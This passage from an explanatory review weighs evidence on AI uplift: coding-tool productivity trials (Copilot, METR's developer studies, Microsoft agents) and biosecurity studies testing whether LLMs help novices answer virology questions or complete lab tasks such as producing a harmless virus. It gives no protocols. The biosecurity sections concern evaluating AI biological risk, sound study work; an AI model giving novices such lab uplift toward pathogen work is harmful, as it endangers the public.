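There is less evidence that people gain more from a tool just by practicing with it. In the Copilot trial, the time saved on email appeared in the first month and then grew little, while the share of workers using Copilot each week fell from 55% to about 37%. Workers with more colleagues who also had Copilot did not benefit significantly more. But few teams had enough licenses to reorganize around it, so the trial was a weak test of what would happen if everyone had access.

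### What the 2026 productivity figures show

If field effects are growing across the economy, national statistics should eventually show it. Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% annual average of the previous decade. In March the economist Jason Furman, previously a skeptic, agreed that AI might be contributing. Imas updated the review to say that the gains were starting to appear, but cautioned that the question was not settled.

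How much productivity growth has sped up depends on the baseline. Brynjolfsson's comparison gives an increase of about 1.3 percentage points. But in the data Furman used in March, productivity grew by 2.8% in the latest year, compared with 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, a difference of only 0.6 points.

Workers' reports of the time they save offer a rough check on these figures. In a US survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), people who used generative AI said it saved them about 5% to 6% of their working hours, or 1.4% of hours across all workers. Even if workers had used every saved hour to produce more, the result would be a one-time gain of about 1.4%, spread over the period since ChatGPT's release. Wider use of AI could plausibly explain a speed-up of 0.6 points in one year, but a speed-up of 1.3 points would require savings to have nearly doubled in a year, or some other cause.

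Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Small gains would be hard to notice, so the survey is weak evidence against an effect of 1% or 2%, but fairly strong evidence that most firms had not seen a large one.

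The evidence from 2023 and 2024 fits the dilution argument well, with large gains on some tasks and small gains across whole jobs and firms. It is harder to judge whether the effect has grown since. National figures cannot separate AI from other causes of growth, and both the Copilot trial and the Danish records end in 2024, before AI agents that carry out whole tasks were in wide use. A small effect measured in those years is therefore an estimate for that period's tools and ways of working, and an employer should measure again after changing either.

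## A worked case: AI coding tools

Researchers have tested AI coding tools on work ranging from a short exercise to developers' own long-running projects. Converted to time per task, the main results range from 56% less to 19% more. In the early studies, results were mostly less favorable when the work was closer to ordinary programming. But the studies also differed in their developers, tools and outcome measures, so the range does not show a single effect shrinking.

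### Set tasks

In 2023, Peng and colleagues published an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. Participants wrote a basic HTTP server, a program that responds to requests from web browsers. Those with Copilot took about 56% less time than those without it.

METR points out that this task is unlike most software development and probably resembles much of the code AI models are trained on. Participants could also see the automated tests their code had to pass.

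In the 2024 Google trial by Paradis and colleagues, AI cut the time spent on the more complex task by only about 21%. In another experiment cited by METR, Weber and colleagues found that developers with AI met a task's requirements at a 65% higher rate, or in about 39% less time per requirement.

All three studies used set tasks, so the move to ordinary work cannot explain why the result fell from 56% to 21%. The harder task is a plausible reason, but the first and second experiments also differed in participants and tools. Google's estimate also has an interval wide enough that chance could explain some of the gap.

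### Field experiments in companies

Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company each gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggests code completions. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combines the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers. Developers who used the assistant completed an estimated 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points.

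If developers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, that increase in tasks equals about 21% less time per task, the same as at Google. By this measure, the effect did not shrink between a set task and ordinary work. However, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46% more tasks, so the close match is partly luck.

A completed task here means a pull request, a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge into the project. METR notes that developers who split their work into smaller pieces can submit more pull requests without getting more done.

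The estimate could also be inflated. With this standard error, an estimated gain has to reach about 20% to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 10%, the combined experiments would have a 16% chance of a significant result, and significant estimates would average about 26%. The published estimate of 26% is therefore consistent with a true gain of 26%, but also with a true gain of 10% if only significant results are published.

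Results for individual companies call for some caution. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites another paper by Cui and colleagues, which found that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) also cites randomized field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

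The 26% is the gain among developers who used the tool, so the average across everyone offered it would be smaller. Less experienced developers used it more and gained more, so a company with mostly senior staff should expect a smaller gain.

### METR's first trial

METR avoided the problem of counting pull requests by having developers list their tasks in advance. Sixteen experienced open-source developers proposed bugs to fix and features to add in projects they regularly worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on that task.

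The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested, so fixing quick but careless code would have added to their reported time.

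Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but METR adjusted it because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts. With so few developers, an estimated slowdown had to reach about 17% to be statistically significant. If the true slowdown was smaller, a significant estimate would have exaggerated it.

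METR considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers already knew their projects well, with five years' experience of them on average.
- The projects were large and complex, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most reported making major changes to its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.
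- The developers were too optimistic about how much AI would help.

In the screen recordings that METR analyzed, developers spent 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. METR cautions that evidence from 16 developers can only suggest causes. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that later models needed far less guidance than those available in February.

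The first four explanations concern the people, projects and tools, so they limit where else the result applies. Someone starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, might have gained from the same AI.

The developers' optimism also matters because they could choose whether to use AI. They didn't use it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where METR allowed it. If they had known when AI would slow them down and cared only about speed, it should not have slowed them down on average. The slowdown, if real, therefore came either from poor use of AI, which is a form of dilution, or from accepting slower work because it was easier, as some reported.

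### What the developers believed

Even after the trial, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, close to the 24% they had forecast. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken 80.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But they misjudged how AI would change those times. Experts did no better when METR asked them to predict the result. On average, 34 economists forecast a time saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists forecast 38%.

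The error casts doubt on other studies that rely on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI had tripled their speed. When METR asked instead how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

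Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But other evidence suggested exaggeration. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures of value. METR looked at public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected.

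For similar reasons, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. The survey also had a small sample and coarse questions.

### Faster at which tasks?

Even accurate estimates of time saved can differ widely, because people change which tasks they do once AI makes some of them faster. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and uplift in the value of their work. If people choose their tasks well, the uplift in value should fall between the other two.

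METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time each pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

| How one measures the gain | Result |
|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (8 hours without AI, 6 with it) | 33% |
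| Value of the work, on METR's assumed formula | 41% |
| Time for the new tasks (12 hours without AI, 8 with it) | 50% |
| Number of pull requests | 100% |

The last row follows from METR's numbers and shows why pull requests can be a misleading measure of productivity. The number of pull requests doubles, but the value of the engineer's work rises by only 41%. This gap does not come from bias, poor measurement, or the engineer splitting work into smaller pieces.

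The differences between measures of uplift grow as AI gets faster. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Developers may use agents for projects they would not otherwise have started. The estimated time savings on such projects can be large even when the projects add little value. METR (2026) therefore treats time savings estimated from records of people's work with coding agents as a soft upper limit on the true uplift.

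Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated more optimistically that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa based the estimate on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and other METR researchers disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

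### METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, partly because more developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a series of programming steps by themselves. The trial had 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI cut time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, it cut time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size between the groups.

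METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to work without AI and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, an average of 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving will be 5%. If the developer withholds only two of the other four, it will be about 16%. Random assignment does not correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial.

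More tasks dropped out after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they cannot use AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on something else for half an hour while it runs. Counting that half hour toward the first task makes AI look slow, but leaving it out can make the task seem to have taken almost no time. Some developers also said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, so a measured time saving might not mean they did the same work faster.

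METR thinks the withheld tasks and missing developers were a minority, which limits how far off the estimate could be. It believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

For the original developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of about 31%. If the two estimates are treated as independent, a rough interval for the drop is 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But only 10 of the original 16 developers took part again, and they may have chosen different tasks, so the change does not measure how much the tools had improved.

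### The programming meta-analysis

Maier and colleagues found a pooled standardized mean difference of 0.73 in controlled studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. These results appear to confirm that gains shrink in realistic settings. The type of setting explained about 36% of the variation in true effects.

However, the evidence for each setting is limited. Only three of the 14 productivity studies took place in companies. The p-value for that group implies an interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, so a gain in companies nearly as large as in controlled studies remains possible.

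Inflated estimates in the studies may also explain some of the gap. Smaller studies reported significantly larger effects, which is what selective publication would produce. Maier and colleagues found no missing studies using trim and fill, and suggest that the pattern could reflect real differences between studies. But trim and fill often misses selection by statistical significance, so this result is weak evidence against selective publication. The average effect was 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in those with a higher risk, though that difference could be due to chance.

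The pooled effect did not rise as studies were added in order of publication, even though AI models improved over that period. Maier and colleagues suggest that model capability may not be the main influence on productivity. Alternatively, the later studies may have covered harder settings, which would hide an improvement. The search ended in December 2025, so it could not include trials of the agents released in 2026.

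The measured effect of AI on learning depends most on whether students can use it in the exam. In studies that allowed this, students with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those without. In studies that did not, they scored 0.06 lower, which is not significantly different from zero. The overall average of 0.14 combines both kinds of study, so it poorly represents the results of either.

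*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found a similar trade-off with agents. In the study, 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code. The agent improved productivity but harmed understanding. Among students with the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well. A company that measures only finished code would miss this gap in understanding, which may make the program harder to fix or extend later.

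### Evidence on newer agents

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company rolled out Claude Code and a similar agent, Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise. The gain lasted the whole period, so it was not just a novelty effect.

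Microsoft did not assign the agents at random, and engineers who were already merging more code were more likely to try Copilot CLI, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis adjusted for such differences. It is also a gain among adopters, so the average across all staff would be smaller. But these engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% comes on top of whatever those tools had added. It is not directly comparable with the 26% at the three companies, where the alternative was working without the assistant.

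Adoption spread between colleagues. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were more than three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it as when none had. A pilot that gives an agent to a few scattered engineers could therefore understate how many would use it after a full rollout.

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) found in data from 718 companies that agents raised coding productivity, but slower code review kept some of the gain from reaching output.

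A randomized trial of researchers who write code had a similar result. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic reports giving 400 social scientists two months of Claude Code, starting in March 2026. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Academic papers often take longer than six months, so the trial could not yet show whether the extra projects would lead to papers.

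The comparison was also weak because free access raised AI use only modestly. For data analysis, 42% of the group with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group, and the gaps for data cleaning and robustness checks were 9 and 11 percentage points. With gaps this small, even a large benefit from using AI would produce only a small difference between the groups. Researchers who had adopted agents before the trial produced more than those who had not, but they may have been more productive anyway.

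METR has since tried a design in which every participant gets AI, so nobody needs to refuse. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for training an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

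That is a large difference between two models released in the same year, but like the 2023 Copilot result, it comes from a single assigned task. It also does not show how either model compares with working without AI. If developers in a typical company switched from one model to the other, the gain could be much smaller for the same reasons that apply to the earlier tools.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic as a whole was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was not a trial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI tools.

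### How much each reason explains

Putting the main randomized results on a single scale shows where the falls occurred.

| Study | Work | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot experiment, 2023 | Small set task | 56% less |
| Google, 2024 | Complex set task | 21% less |
| Three companies, developers who used the tool | Ordinary work | About 21% less |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own tasks | 19% more |
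| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Developers' own tasks | 18% less |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | Developers' own tasks | 4% less |

Measured uplift fell by 75 percentage points between the first result and METR's first trial, and 35 of those points are the difference between the two experiments that used set tasks. Changes in the task, the participants and the tool probably explain much of that 35-point gap, and the rest could be because the first estimate was too high. A large repeat of the server experiment would distinguish between these two explanations, but it would have to use the original version of Copilot.

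The other 40 points are the gap between the three companies and METR's first trial. The two intervals do not overlap, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The companies included many less experienced developers and counted pull requests, while METR timed experts on projects they knew very well. The main reason for the gap is therefore most likely that the studies measured different effects.

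Poor use also contributed. If METR's estimate is right and the developers cared only about speed, poor use lowered their result by at least 19 points, the amount by which it fell below zero. How much of the gap this explains depends on how well developers at the three companies used their tool, because poor use would have lowered the companies' result too.

Downward bias matters most in METR's second trial. AI probably saved those developers more time than the measured 4% or 18%, but no one can calculate the correction without knowing how much AI would have helped with the tasks they withheld. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem, since developers who relied heavily on AI could have chosen not to take part.

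The change in target therefore probably explains the largest part of the apparent fall, although nobody can reliably say what percentage. The rise between METR's two trials is also hard to break down, because the models improved, developers had more practice and the choice of tasks changed at the same time. If a company's engineers already use older AI tools, the most relevant figure for deciding whether to buy a coding agent now is the 24% rise in merged pull requests at Microsoft. The company should still expect a smaller gain in finished software, particularly if its code review is already slow.

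## A second worked case: novices, AI and biology tasks

The results differ even more in biology than in programming. Novices using AI showed a large gain on questions answered at a computer but no significant gain at a laboratory bench. The two studies used much the same generation of models, so differences in the AI explain little of the gap. Both were controlled studies on set tasks, so neither measured real use.

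### From testing models to testing people

For years, evaluators judged biological risk mainly by giving AI models exam-style questions. This worked while models scored below experts, because a model that doesn't know the answer is unlikely to help an amateur much. By early 2025, models' scores were no longer low enough to be reassuring. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the bench trial's senior authors.

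A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because a novice still has to ask the right question, recognize a bad answer and do the work by hand. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how the biosecurity group SecureBio moved beyond asking "does the model know biology" to asking whether it gives people harmful capabilities they would otherwise lack.

The first sizable studies with human participants tested planning on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, summarizes two of these, both from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that using GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly compared with using the internet alone, and the gain was not statistically significant. The research organization RAND had teams play attackers and found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without an LLM. The models used are long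 out of date, and neither study tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

### Novices answering questions

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between using LLMs and working without them. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on two sets of longer computer-based problems. Most did a single problem, either with or without LLMs. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problem.

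Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. People with LLMs did better on seven of the eight task sets. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Practical questions about pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| Coding problem with the largest gap | 0.167 | 0.778 |
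| Long virology problem | 0.582 | 0.534 |

On the long virology problem, every participant received the published paper that the task was about. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed most of the LLMs' advantage, because participants had to interpret the paper but not find it. If so, some of the gain on other tasks may have come from finding information faster. But only about 15 people attempted this problem, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

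The strict scoring also makes the gain look larger. In three of the sets, participants had to pick out all the correct statements from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. If each question has five statements and people without LLMs judge each one correctly 55% of the time, they will get all five right about 5% of the time. If LLMs raise the rate for each statement to 70%, the share of fully correct answers rises to about 17%. These invented figures reproduce the study's overall result, even though accuracy on each statement is only about 1.3 times as high. People with LLMs also did better when the researchers gave partial credit, so strict scoring does not explain the whole gain.

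The study is also smaller than its number of answers makes it look, because ten people supplied nearly all the written ones. They worked both with and without LLMs, which largely cancels out differences in ability but not differences in how much each person benefits. If that benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over ten people has a standard error of about 3 points, however many questions they answer. The result is good evidence of a large gain for these ten people but weaker evidence of how large the gain would be for novices in general.

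Participants could also submit the model's answer, and about 80% of those with LLMs asked for direct answers to key questions. Many would have scored higher if they had copied more often. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with LLMs scored 0.253. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. On the broad academic test Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with LLMs scored higher than the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211.

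On three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with LLMs also outscored experts who had only the internet. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

### A pilot with ten people

A correct answer is of limited use to someone who can't do the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot test of practical skill at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

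On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without. The risk ratio is 3, but a difference at least this large in favor of the ChatGPT group would occur by chance about one time in four if ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had finished. The paper describes one additional success in the control group, which would make two, but gives that group's total as three.

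Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups' results. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the procedure was too easy for this purpose, because there is little benefit to measure if most people finish without the tool. They found the qualitative observations more useful than the success rates. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

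### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger, and its tasks turned out to be too hard instead of too easy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. All had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no instructions for reaching each goal. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

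Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, reports these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Five people without LLMs and four with them completed all three, a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people with LLMs had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

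The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the LLM group succeeded more often and about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (80% with LLMs and 63% without). The second comparison is less reliable because people in the two groups may have dropped out for different reasons, and because growing cells was only one of several tasks the researchers compared. Even a real gain in growing cells could do little for overall completion, since so few people in either group assembled the DNA.

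LLMs also seemed to help people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the LLM group. These results depend on each other, because someone who never starts a task misses all of its later steps, so a chance lead at the first step can persist to the last. In a statistical model that treated each person's furthest step as a single outcome, the probability of a benefit was 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is fairly good evidence that LLMs helped people make more progress, but not that they helped people finish more tasks.

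After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one model, which assumes that LLMs have related effects on different tasks, so a task with many successes informs the estimate for a task with few. For completing the core tasks, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, it gave 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval around 0.79 also has an upper limit of 2.62, but this is a coincidence, as the two intervals describe different effects.

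The pooled estimate uses far more of the data than a count of nine successes. But the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and it depends on the tasks being similar enough to combine. LLMs appeared to have opposite effects on growing cells and assembling DNA, although chance could also explain that. The most plausible reading is that LLMs help modestly on average, but the trial does not establish this.

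### What the wide interval leaves possible

If 6.6% of people finish without LLMs, as in the control group, the interval for the main outcome is consistent with about 1.6% to 17% finishing with them. The 6.6% is also uncertain, because five successes among 76 people could reflect a true rate of roughly 3% to 15%.

The interval even includes the ratio of 2.15 that the researchers designed the trial to detect. The experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had also expected a larger effect, forecasting completion rates of 12% without LLMs and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. The trial clearly contradicts the predicted completion rates with LLMs, but it doesn't rule out either ratio.

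Still, some values inside the interval fit the data better than others. By a rough calculation, the observed risk ratio is about three times as likely if LLMs have no effect as if they double the completion rate, and about ten times as likely if they have no effect as if they triple it. Someone who had considered no effect and a doubling equally likely, and nothing else possible, should now lower the chance of a doubling from one in two to about one in four, which is still a serious possibility.

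### Why 4.16 and 0.79 do not measure a shrinkage

The figures aren't directly comparable, because 4.16 is an odds ratio and 0.79 is a risk ratio. The completion counts in the bench trial give an odds ratio of 0.78, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.0. Using the same scale removes the simplest difference between the studies, but others remain.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
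| People | 57 novices, ten of whom answered the written questions | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Models | Several from the first half of 2025, with safeguards | Mostly the same generation, without safety classifiers |
| Alternative | Internet without AI | Internet without AI, and no messaging or posting |
| Tasks | Questions and computer-based problems | Physical work at a bench |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per problem | 156 hours in total |
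| Outcome | Accuracy of answers | Completion of all three core tasks |
| Rate without LLMs | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Odds ratio | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.78 (about 0.2 to 3.0) |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because results this far apart would occur only about 2% of the time if the true odds ratio were the same in both studies. But how much smaller the effect was at the bench is very uncertain. Dividing one odds ratio by the other gives about 5, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 22. Even if the studies had measured the same effect, we couldn't tell from these results whether it had shrunk slightly or almost disappeared.

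The studies measured different effects. A novice can copy a model's answer into a form, but at the bench they still have to carry out the lab work. The bench outcome also required success on three different tasks, and more than 80% of each group failed at assembling the DNA and at producing the virus. The change in target is therefore the most obvious reason for the gap, though dilution may also contribute if LLMs gave good advice that people could not use.

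Low power makes a result imprecise, so the bench trial might have missed a real benefit. But it does not push the estimate downward on average, so it does not belong on that list. Judging by this outcome alone, a larger trial could just as well have found a risk ratio below 0.79 as above it.

In the bench trial, LLMs gave no clear advantage even on a part of the job that required no manual skill. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to work out at a computer which materials they needed. People with LLMs submitted their first request sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without them. This is some evidence against the idea that LLMs help with thinking but not with physical work.

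One likely reason is that test questions come with the relevant facts, in an expert's wording. Novices at the bench had to decide what to ask and which details to include. As Hong and colleagues point out, novices may also not notice that an answer is wrong or not know how to follow it up. Similarly, in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did much better when given a complete description of a case than when participants had to describe it themselves.

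### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The published results left it unclear whether people failed because the LLMs misled them or because they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with LLMs as requesting the correct materials, but many of those 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

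| Stage of the DNA task | People with LLMs |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the LLM group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the correct materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 56 people chose correctly and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. In the new count, only 29 had chosen correctly, which raised the success rate to 41%. About half of the people who requested materials never had a plan that could work. The researchers found that the models often gave incorrect advice, but that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better.

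As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the LLM group. The control group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of slightly below 1. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work, and many of the others might have failed even with one.

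The new analysis traced these failures only among people with LLMs, so it does not measure uplift, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. But it weakens the claim that lack of hands-on experience was the whole barrier, and it identifies a part of the barrier that better models could remove even if users stayed the same.

### How far the result should lower concern

There are good reasons to find the bench result reassuring. The participants had equipment, materials and eight weeks, and their LLMs ran without safety classifiers, yet only nine of 153 completed the core tasks. A real attempt would be harder, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some procedures and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. In the METR post, the senior author concludes that the risk from AI in mid-2025 was lower than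 most experts had inferred from test scores alone.

The restrictions on the control group may even have made LLMs look more useful than they would be outside the trial. Its members could read online forums but could not post questions or email anyone for help. People outside a trial could do both. If human advice can replace much of what an LLM provides, the LLM adds less for people who can get that advice.

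Critics of novice trials argue that the result understates the risk, partly because the most worrying people may not be novices. Someone with partial training can ask better questions, spot errors and do more of the work, so an LLM might only need to fill a few gaps. Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that prior biology experience changed how much the LLM helped with growing cells. But everyone in the trial had very little experience, so the finding doesn't establish how much an LLM would help trained biologists.

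On the other hand, experienced people have less to gain on tasks they already know, as the customer-support studies showed. There are also far more novices, so even a small effect on them could matter. A trial of one group does not measure the average effect on the other. AI developers have tested trained biologists, but mainly on written plans.

Another objection is that participants used the LLMs poorly. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them.

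Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the evidence is weak. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit is still possible. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

Whether poor use makes the trial's estimate too low depends on which effect we want to estimate. If we want to know what happens when ordinary novices get access to an LLM, poor use is part of the effect. If we want to know what a determined person could achieve after months of practice, perhaps with tools that others have built around the model, the trial probably understates the effect. Risk assessments often concern the second question. The average across 77 paid volunteers could stay near zero even if LLMs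 made a large difference to one or two of them, and nine successes are far too few to detect such a difference.

The limited time could bias the result in either direction. Participants could not study or use their assigned tools outside the sessions, and many ran out of time. Since the LLM group was ahead at most steps, a longer trial might have turned some of that progress into completed work. But the control group might also have caught up. The LLM group's six-day lead in growing cells would matter less in a six-month trial, at least if the outcome were completion rather than speed.

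The most serious objection is that the models are out of date. Most of the LLMs in the trial dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The reanalysis gives a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, which no longer make some of the errors that stopped people in 2025. It does not show how much more, because people who get past one error may be stopped by the next obstacle.

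No bench trial with 2026 models, or with experienced biologists, appears to have been published. Until one is, the 2025 result is better evidence of how hard the work is for unaided novices than of how much an LLM would now help them. An evaluator assessing a current model should treat 1.42 as an estimate for mid-2025 models, and should not treat 2.62 as an upper limit on what newer ones can do.

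## Designing an uplift study whose result carries over

The Los Alamos pilot and the larger bench trial both had design problems before they began. The pilot used a task that left little room for uplift, and the bench trial used tasks so hard that 153 participants were too few.

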